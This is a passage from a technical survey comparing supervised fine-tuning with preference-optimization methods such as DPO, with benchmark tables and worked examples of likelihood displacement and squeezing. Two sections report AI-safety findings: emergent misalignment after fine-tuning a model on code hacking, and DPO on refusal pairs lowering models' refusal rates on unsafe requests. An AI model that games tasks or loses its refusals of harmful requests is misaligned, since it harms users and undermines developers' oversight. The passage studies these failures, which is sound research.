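Yu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of step matters, using PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on fresh samples from the model. Plain PPO reached 79.6% on MATH. Resuming from a random step gave 79.9%, and resuming from the highest-advantage step gave almost 88%. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the choice of step and not just from the additional samples. More rollouts per step also helped, up to about 12. This doesn't contradict Hwang and colleagues, because in a method that averages rollouts, adding more makes the estimate more accurate without changing the standard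 for judging a step.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) makes step-level preference training the first stage in teaching a model to correct itself, on the grounds that incorrect solutions may share long correct beginnings with correct ones. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 incorrect solutions sampled during training had at least one correct step before the first error, and that the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps on average.

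They then applied the principle to reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A separate model flags the first error, the steps before it can earn a partial reward, and what comes after is penalized. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k over rewards based only on the final answer. As supporting evidence, they report that on 8 of 30 AIME problems, all 32 ordinary attempts failed but at least one continuation from a correct beginning succeeded. This figure needs care because each of those problems may have had as many as 1,024 further attempts, with 32 continuations from each of up to 32 correct beginnings.

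The compute needed to estimate step values is the main obstacle to using them on current models. Yu and colleagues report an overhead of 1.8 times the usual data preparation, and had to group steps for very long solutions. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), whose paper *InT* shares two authors with the 2024 study, say branched rollouts take too much compute to be practical for reasoning traces. In the incorrect traces they examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. With four rollouts per step, a trace of 100 steps would need 400 continuations.

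An alternative method finds the error without rollouts. Qwen3-4B-Instruct compares its own failed solution with a human-written reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes a replacement. On 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, continuing from the original wrong step succeeded 0.07% of the time and solved 29 problems at least once. Continuing from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time and solved 80.

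Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the correct beginning plus the replacement, using plain SFT and no rejected text. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was about 14 points higher than the original model's. Because this gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning, it can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

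## The same pairs trained with and without the rejected answer

Most of the comparisons so far, such as Hwang and colleagues' test of step-level pairs, changed both the correct text and the penalty on incorrect text. A cleaner test is to train one model on only the chosen answers from a set of preference pairs, train another on both the chosen and rejected answers, and compare the two. Five papers run this test or a close variant, and their results differ on whether the rejected answers help.

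### Code infilling, where SFT was enough

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses code infilling, the autocomplete task in which a model sees the code before and after a gap and fills the gap. The dataset has about 100,000 gaps from public code in eight programming languages. For each gap, the chosen answer is what the developer wrote. The rejected answer is a version that GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 corrupted by inventing a method name, adding a parameter that doesn't exist, using an undefined variable or importing a fictitious package.

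They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in three ways: SFT on the developers' text, DPO on the pairs, and ORPO, which adds a mild penalty to SFT. The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps and targets the same four kinds of error. The table shows the percentage of completions that matched the developer's text exactly.

| Model | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
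| 3B | 45.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
| 7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 24.2 |
| 7B, surplus lines cut off | 48.8 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 25.8 |

ORPO leads SFT by a point or less, which is within the sampling error of about a point on 1,950 problems, so the two are tied. Adding the rejected completions brought no measurable gain once the model was already being trained to imitate the developers' text. DPO training on the same pairs left the model scoring far below where it started.

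Erfanian and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the pairs were already hard, so the choice of examples provides most of the information that contrasting them with the rejected text would add. SFT doesn't use the rejected text, so the model could only get this information from which gaps are in the training set. But they didn't select the main training set by difficulty. They measured difficulty as the share of three smaller GPT models that accepted the corrupted text as correct, and used it only in a side experiment with 5,000 examples per level. Training on easy, medium and hard examples gave scores of 32.7, 37.4 and 37.7.

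That is weak support, because in earlier runs with about 16,600 examples per level, the levels finished within a point of each other. In another experiment, training on 5,000 random examples gave only 18.7, even though most of the pool was hard, so something other than difficulty affects these small runs much more than difficulty does. A simpler explanation for SFT's success is that the developer's own text is an excellent example, and reproducing it scores well on the test.

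The other reason is that infilling depends on stopping in the right place, and DPO favors completions that run past the gap. SFT trains the model to stop at the end of the gap in every example. These pairs give DPO much less information about stopping, because the two completions usually differ in one identifier and end at the same point. The upward and downward pushes on the probability of stopping there largely cancel, as they do for a shared opening. Erfanian and colleagues add that DPO can favor any text that differs from the rejected completion, including text that overruns the gap.

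DPO's completions did run too long. Cutting each one to the developer's number of lines raised the 7B model's average similarity to the correct text from 0.36 to 0.62 (out of 1). But exact matches rose by only 1.6 points, and the model was still 23 points behind the untrained model when both models' completions were cut this way. The cut can't remove extra text on the same line, so it somewhat understates the effect of overrunning. Even so, overrunning seems to explain only part of the damage. A fall in the probability of the developer's text itself could account for the rest, but Erfanian and colleagues don't report the log-probabilities needed to check this.

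They also tuned the methods very unevenly, completing 31 SFT runs but only four contrastive ones, one per method and model size. They give no $\beta$ or learning rate for DPO, and describe no SFT stage before it. The collapse was not uniform, since the 3B DPO model beat SFT on two small sets of Python problems, by 19.5% to 11.0% on multi-line gaps and by 47.2% to 41.7% on random spans. SFT had taught the 3B model to write short completions, which hurt it on longer gaps. The ORPO result is therefore decent evidence that the rejected text was unnecessary here, but the DPO result is much weaker evidence of how DPO would have performed if it had been tuned and started from the SFT model.

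### When the chosen answers are weaker than the model

The examples used for SFT in that experiment were excellent. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case, in which the chosen answer is worse than what the model can already write. They took UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs from various models, removed every response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the rest. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

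| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered both models' performance towards the level of the weaker answers, while DPO raised it slightly. Geng and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta. If the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some informative way, a model can learn what makes an answer better and then produce answers better than both.

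A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows this extrapolation. They defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three headings preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the count to 1.1, and pairing three headings with three left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The contrast within each pair therefore drove the change. It gave the model no information about where to stop, which didn't matter here because more headings were better by definition. In code infilling, where a correct answer has to be the right length, this would be a problem.

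In a more realistic test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts. Its answers were used as the chosen ones, and a 3B model from the same family supplied the rejected ones, so the 8B model never saw a chosen answer better than its own. Its average score was 63.9 before training, 62.7 after SFT on its own answers, 64.3 after DPO and 63.2 after DPO with the pairs reversed. The ordering fits the hypothesis, but DPO raised the score by only 0.4 points.

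The largest gains came from a full-scale recipe, Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. Its preference data uses answers written by large models and rated by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B SFT model, but paired answers from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with answers from the 1.5B version and always labelled the 3B model's answer as preferred, without rating either. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When they paired the 1.5B model's answers with a 0.5B model's and labelled the 1.5B model's as preferred, the average still rose to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself scores only 45.8.

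"Weaker" here means weaker on average. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the 31.2 of the Tülu model it helped train, so its mathematics answers were not weak. About a third of the 6.2-point average gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which scores chat responses.

Geng and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO using chosen answers from Qwen models of different sizes. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and it helped more as the answering model got stronger. DPO achieved most of its gain once the chosen answers were about as good as the model's own. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. That comparison favors DPO, because for each model that supplied chosen answers, they used DPO's best result across several sets of rejected answers. They also point out that the starting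 model had already been through SFT on strong answers, which left less for further SFT to add.

A positive delta between chosen and rejected answers does not always improve the model. DPO made the Tülu model worse when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers came from the 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that both were so much better than the Tülu model's own answers that making either less likely suppressed good behavior.

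### Why a contrast between two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts points by which side of a plane they fall on. A direction $\theta$ describes each classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a less accurate one, $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student along

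$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The better teacher points more nearly along $\theta^*$, so the difference has a positive component in the true direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors enter the update too. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosine of each classifier's angle to $\theta^*$, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the part of each direction (scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which is its error. Training starts out by improving the student if

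$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large when the better teacher makes the same errors as the student, because training then reinforces them. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero. For an 80%-accurate student and randomly drawn teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

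The gain is small, though. With those accuracies and completely unrelated errors, the student peaks at about 80.2% and then gets worse as the teachers' errors accumulate. The same idealized model also doesn't explain why SFT does harm. Imitating the 70% teacher alone would first raise the student to about 81.8% and only later lower it towards 70%. The initial rise happens because averaging two classifiers with unrelated errors cancels some of those errors. So the theorem shows that the contrast can improve the student, but the evidence that it beats imitation comes from the experiments.

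### Steering away from misconduct

*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) makes the strongest claim that the rejected answers are necessary, but offers the least evidence for it. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of misconduct makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Kolář fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a code-hacking task with SFT and added a DPO loss with a weight of 0.1. To create the DPO pairs, the model reviewed its own answers for ethics, and each answer it judged unethical was used as the rejected answer and paired with a newly generated ethical alternative.

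A larger Qwen model then scored the answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. Over five runs, the average was 91 with the added DPO loss and 85 with no countermeasure. Kolář reports that attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, without negative examples, "were not successful". The paper doesn't give the scores, number of runs or settings for these attempts, and omits them from its table of alternative methods.

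Geng and colleagues' results make the failure plausible. If the model wrote the ethical alternatives itself, it could already produce them, and imitating them would teach it little. But SFT on good answers may also have failed because the much larger SFT loss on the hacking task outweighed it. With only one model, one main scenario and one sentence to go on, we can't tell these explanations apart.

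### When the labels are often wrong

Contrasting a chosen answer with a rejected one is useful only if the chosen answer is actually better. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied what happens when it often isn't, using a small model in place of an unreliable human supervisor. In the paper's most detailed experiment, Gemma 2B wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, many of them wrong, and Mistral 7B was trained on them with SFT. A classifier built on Gemma 2B then compared pairs of Mistral's answers and labeled one answer in each pair as better. These labeled pairs were used for several rounds of DPO.

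They compared this with iterative label refinement (ILR), which uses the same kind of verdict to correct the SFT data over repeated rounds.

1. Split the SFT dataset in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write a new solution for every problem in the half it did not train on, so that it can't simply repeat a memorized error.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new solution with the one in the dataset, and replace the old solution if the new one wins. At most 15% of the dataset changes in a round.
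4. Train a new model from the original pretrained one, by SFT on the corrected dataset.

ILR removes the losing solution from the dataset and never trains the model to lower its probability. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K after each round. The second row is a DPO variant whose pairs compare a new answer with the existing solution, as ILR's do. The third row is a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels.

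| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, new answer against existing solution | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| DPO with a noise-tolerant loss (cDPO) | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Ye and colleagues found the same ordering in three other settings, including one with a 70-billion-parameter model writing database queries. They attribute DPO's failure to a dilemma over $\beta$. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from its reference, which is necessary to unlearn the errors it picked up from SFT. But when the judge's verdicts are unreliable, the model also learns the judge's mistakes. A large $\beta$ prevents this but leaves the old errors in place. When they replaced the judge with one that had access to the right answers, the dilemma disappeared. DPO then improved on SFT, and smaller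 values of $\beta$ worked better.

This DPO baseline is better tuned than the one in the infilling study. Ye and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 and trained on only the 15% of verdicts in which the judge was most confident, after finding that using all of them lowered first-round accuracy from about 36% to 32%. But ILR and DPO differ in more than whether they train on the rejected answer. ILR also restarts from the pretrained model each round, so it can discard errors that DPO has to undo. The second row of the table rules out the choice of pairs as the main cause of the difference in results, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of having no penalty on the rejected answer.

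The judge's verdicts were necessary, since performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced solutions without consulting the judge. As in Setlur and colleagues' filtering test, information about errors was useful for cleaning the examples, even though training did not penalize wrong answers.

Ye and colleagues also ran a small study with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, ILR again improved more than DPO, which levelled off. DPO did make some progress here, and they suggest that comparing the answers was fairly easy even under time pressure.

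DPO may have failed for Ye and colleagues and worked for Geng and colleagues because the errors in their labels came from different sources. Error rates alone don't explain the difference. Geng and colleagues labelled answers by model size, and a GPT-4o judge disagreed with about one in five of those labels, yet relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts brought no improvement on average (62.9 against 63.4). In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the judge and the model that wrote the demonstrations were built on the same 2B model. The student had learned the 2B model's mistakes from the demonstrations, and a judge prone to the same mistakes would tend to approve of them. This is the bad case in the logistic regression condition, where the preferred side shares the student's errors. Ye and colleagues point out that errors in their setting are systematic and not random, but neither group tested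 this explanation directly. If it is right, DPO should do better with an equally inaccurate judge from an unrelated family of models.

### Reliability, new solutions and the effect of more training

An automatic checker that has the right answer avoids most of this trouble, and *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one. The paper trains agents to translate a question into a formal logic program, run it through the Z3 solver, read the result and revise the program until they are ready to answer. A larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, generated about 14,000 attempts. SFT used the 10,785 best, each with a correct answer and a program that passed the paper's quality checks. DPO then trained the SFT model to prefer good attempts over 2,995 failed ones and 464 that had reached the right answer with weak formal support.

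They tested Qwen models of three sizes on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Stage | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Before training | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| 4B | SFT, then DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| 27B | Before training | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
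| 27B | SFT, then DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

At 4B, most of the improvement came from SFT. DPO added few newly solved problems because pass@4 was already 99.5%. The DPO model solved 25 problems that the SFT model had failed on all four attempts, and failed 8 that the SFT model had solved. Consistency had more room to improve, and DPO raised pass^4 by 2.5 points. The gain is smaller, 0.8 points, when averaged over shared benchmarks, as Ganguly and colleagues do for their direct comparison. At 27B, where SFT had slightly lowered consistency, DPO raised pass^4 by 1.2 points on the same average.

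DPO also improved the programs behind the answers. The verified-correct rate counts an attempt only if the answer is right and its solver calls include a real verdict, a non-trivial program, and a program that mentions at least a quarter of the problem's key words. DPO raised this rate by 5.0 points at 4B and 4.6 points at 27B. But the pairs had been sorted by the same checks, so DPO trained the model fairly directly on what the rate measures.

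DPO did no damage here, unlike in the infilling study. Both the task and the procedure were different. Ganguly and colleagues ran DPO after SFT had levelled off, when the model had already learned how to finish an attempt. They used $\beta=0.1$ and a sixth of the SFT learning rate.

The DPO model had also trained for longer than the SFT model. To control for this, Ganguly and colleagues gave another copy of the 4B SFT model more SFT, using the same amount of computation as DPO. They tested all three models on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks.

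| 4B model | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |

Further SFT matched DPO on pass^4 without using any rejected attempts, so the gain in reliability, which looked like DPO's main contribution, may come more from the extra training than from the contrast between correct and rejected attempts. DPO did better on pass@4, which stayed roughly the same under DPO but fell by 1.5 points with further SFT. That drop would be expected if more imitation concentrates the model on solutions it already favors.

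The differences are 15 or 20 problems in 1,000, and Ganguly and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the pattern is tentative. They ran this control only at 4B and give no verified-correct rate for the model with more SFT. It is therefore still unknown whether the rejected attempts led to the better programs, or to the recovery in consistency at 27B.

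## How penalising a wrong answer can lower the right one

Erfanian and colleagues' infilling models did far worse after DPO than before it, possibly because the correct completions became less likely. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the margin, which is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. Suppose training moves a chosen answer from a log-probability of −10 to −12 and a rejected answer from −11 to −20. The chosen answer has lost 2 and the rejected answer 9, so the margin has grown from 0 to 7. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.403, even though the chosen answer has become about 7.4 times less likely ($e^2\approx7.4$).

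If training had instead raised the chosen answer to −8 and lowered the rejected one to −16, the margin and loss would be the same, at 7 and 0.403. In the first case, the two answers together drop from about 62 millionths of the total probability to about 6 millionths, and other outputs gain the difference. The harm depends on which outputs gain. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, so a fall for one wording is harmless if other correct wordings gain the probability.

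### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the outputs that become more likely are about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt gives a statement and the model has to agree or disagree in one word. They first trained small models briefly with SFT on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over the runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained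 were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

This seems to contradict the earlier three-answer example, in which DPO always raised the chosen answer. That example gave each answer its own independent logit. A real model computes a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $\mathbf{h}$, from the text so far, and each token $z$ has its own fixed-length list, $\mathbf{W}_z$. The token's logit is the inner product of the two (multiply matching entries and add up). When DPO changes $\mathbf{h}$ to favor one word over another, it therefore changes every word's logit, by an amount proportional to

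$$\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\;\mathbf{W}_{y^+}-\mathbf{W}_{y^-}\rangle$$

Suppose the words differ along one dimension from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, so DPO pushes $\mathbf{h}$ in the positive direction. Each unit of movement lowers the logit for "Never" by 2, lowers the logit for "No" by 1 and raises the logit for "Yes" by 1.

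| Movement of the hidden embedding | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 unit | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 2 units | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" widens at every step, as DPO requires. But "No" differs from "Never" here by being less negative, and "Yes" is even less negative than "No".

Razin and colleagues then showed the same thing in a realistic setting, training models to refuse unsafe requests more often. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench. They used a judge model to mark refusals as preferred over compliance, and a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models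 had already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never".

### The CHES score and filtering

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how strongly a pair will push its own chosen answer down, which they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $\mathbf{s}^+$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen answer, and $\mathbf{s}^-$ for the same sum over the rejected answer. Then

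$$\text{CHES}=\langle \mathbf{s}^+,\mathbf{s}^-\rangle-\|\mathbf{s}^+\|^2$$

The first term is large if the model represents the two answers similarly, so that lowering one also lowers the other. The second term reflects how strongly the push to raise the chosen answer reinforces that answer. If $\mathbf{s}^+=(2,1)$ and $\mathbf{s}^-=(4,1)$, the score is 9 − 5 = 4, and the theory predicts displacement. If $\mathbf{s}^-=(-1,2)$, the score is 0 − 5 = −5, and the theory predicts little or none. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, so the score needed an empirical test.

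Researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. So two answers can share most of their words without causing displacement, and a developer has to run the model over the pairs to find the ones likely to cause it.

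In the refusal experiment, DPO raised the refusal rate when trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length because long rejected answers inflate the score. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Filtering had to discard most of the data, since keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

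Much of the benefit may come from keeping pairs with one refusal and one compliant response, which teach refusal and made up most of the pairs that survived the filter. Dropping pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses, without computing the score, might have worked nearly as well. That wouldn't remove anything when a checker sorts the answers, because every pair already has one correct and one incorrect answer. Razin and colleagues didn't test whether CHES filtering helps in that setting. They also point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless.

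### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain the fall in the right answer's probability by how unlikely the rejected answer already is, whereas the CHES score is based on how similar the two answers are. They show that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves probability towards whatever the model already favors, which they call the squeezing effect.

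In this example, a model has four possible next tokens: a wrong favourite with probability 0.80, the correct token with 0.10, another wrong token with 0.09, and a rare wrong token with 0.01. Training penalises the rare token with one step of size 1, treating the logits as independent parameters.

1. The rare token's logit falls by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.99.
2. Every other logit rises by that token's own probability: 0.80 for the favorite, 0.10 for the correct token and 0.09 for the other wrong one.
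3. Softmax takes exponentials, so the favorite's share grows by a factor of $e^{0.80}=2.23$ before rescaling, and the correct token's by only $e^{0.10}=1.11$.
4. Rescaling divides everything by the new total, which is 1.99. The favorite still gains, but the correct token loses almost half its probability.

| Penalty on | Wrong favorite | Correct | Other wrong | Rare wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
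| Rare wrong token | 0.893 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Wrong favorite | 0.749 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

The rare token's probability could fall by at most 0.01, yet the most likely token's probability rose by 0.093, with nearly all of the increase coming from the other two tokens. Penalising the most likely token instead raises the correct token's probability. The effect is therefore worst for off-policy pairs, whose rejected answers come from another model or a person and may be ones the trained model would almost never write.

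DPO's upward push on the chosen answer offsets the squeeze while the chosen and rejected answers share the same text, but Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates once they diverge. The weight in the DPO gradient does little to limit squeezing at first, because it starts at 0.5 even if the rejected answer is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to these already unlikely answers, because the weight often doesn't reduce the downward push on them enough.

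To test the explanation, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both answers and replies to unrelated questions. During DPO, the log-probabilities of all of these fell. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data), a faster rise than SFT produced for the chosen answers (−130 to −90). Probability had become far more concentrated on the model's top choices, as the squeezing effect predicts, though this measure does not show whether those tokens make a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

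More SFT before DPO made the later fall steeper, because it had already concentrated the model's predictions. The proposed remedy is to run the preliminary SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers are no longer rare when DPO starts to penalise them. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained on chosen answers only, with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as judge. The drawback is that the model first learns to imitate the answers it should avoid. This may not matter much in dialogue data, where the rejected answer is often a decent reply, but the risk is greater with incorrect mathematical solutions, which the experiments did not include.

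Sampling both answers from the current model also avoids unlikely rejected answers, but this alone doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were the model's own responses, and Llama's refusals still fell by more than half. A pair can cause displacement because its rejected answer is too unlikely or because its two answers are too similar, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

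### Changing the loss

Instead of choosing different pairs, a developer can change the loss so that a fall in the chosen answer costs something. The most common change adds an SFT term, also called a negative log-likelihood term, on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets its strength. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a narrower correction, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the margin only if the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

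$$m_{\text{pos}}=m-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\right)$$

A third option gives each answer its own target. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, define $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, the scaled change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-r(y^-)\big)$$

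The table applies each loss to the example at the start of this section, with $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=5$.

| Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | DPO | DPO with SFT term | DPO-Positive | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (−10, −11) | 0.693 | 10.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Chosen falls (−12, −20) | 0.403 | 12.403 | 0.854 | 1.139 |
| Chosen rises (−8, −16) | 0.403 | 8.403 | 0.403 | 1.072 |

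With the SFT term or DPO-Positive, the bad outcome now has a higher loss than the starting point, but only because the constants are large enough. With $\alpha$ below about 0.145, or $\lambda$ below 3.5, the loss would still fall as the chosen answer became less likely, so the developer has to tune the constant in either remedy. The DPO-Positive penalty stops acting once the chosen answer is back at its reference probability, while the SFT term keeps pushing that probability up.

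Separate targets don't rule out the bad outcome, which still lowers the loss from 1.386 to 1.139, but they change how hard training pushes on each answer afterwards. Under DPO, both answers share one weight, which has dropped to 0.33 by this point. With separate targets, the weight has risen to 0.55 on the chosen answer and dropped to 0.29 on the rejected one, so training pushes the chosen answer up almost twice as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

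### The added SFT term in practice

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* made the SFT term popular for reasoning. In its method, Iterative RPO, a model writes solutions, trains on pairs of correct and incorrect ones (judged by final answer) with the combined loss, and then repeats the cycle. Llama-2-70b-chat reached 61.8% on GSM8K after ordinary DPO and 73.1% after one round with the SFT term. The run with the SFT term started from a model already trained with SFT on the chosen solutions, so the added term may not account for the whole difference. Doubling the data for a single round gave 74.8%.

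*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the combination for reasoning, with equal weights on the two terms. It argues that DPO alone can teach a model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without teaching it to write the correct ones.

Adding an SFT term also brings back some of the drawbacks of SFT. Lin and Han compared a DPO-plus-SFT recipe with their own method, which uses separate targets, on Qwen3-8B. The two differed by only 0.4 to 1.4 points on three sets of competition problems. But accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 83.0% to 81.5% with DPO plus SFT and rose to 84.1% with their method.

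### Separate targets for correct and incorrect answers

Surgical Post-Training changes the pairs as well as the loss. Lin and Han collect Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to mathematics problems and have a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct them with as few edits as possible. They use the correction as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, and keep a pair only if at least 40% of the corrected text also appears, in the same order, in the original. About 4,000 pairs cost $278 in Gemini fees, and training took 16 minutes on eight GPUs.

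They then trained the same model on these pairs with several losses, both with and without the rejected answers. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on finding winning moves in Connect Four, and on IFEval.

| Training | Uses rejected answers | Mathematics | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT | No | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
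| Reward-SFT | No | 45.3 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | Yes | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Separate targets | Yes | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| Separate targets, moving threshold | Yes | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO barely changed the mathematics score. During the run, the chosen answers' log-probabilities stopped making lasting gains while those of the rejected answers fell sharply, so most of the increase in the margin came from the rejected answers. Training on the same pairs with separate targets raised the score by about 5 points. The version in the last row compares $r(y)$ with a running average of recent values instead of with zero, which keeps the upward push from fading as the chosen answers improve. It also lets the model move further from the reference, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 48.9% to 46.8%.

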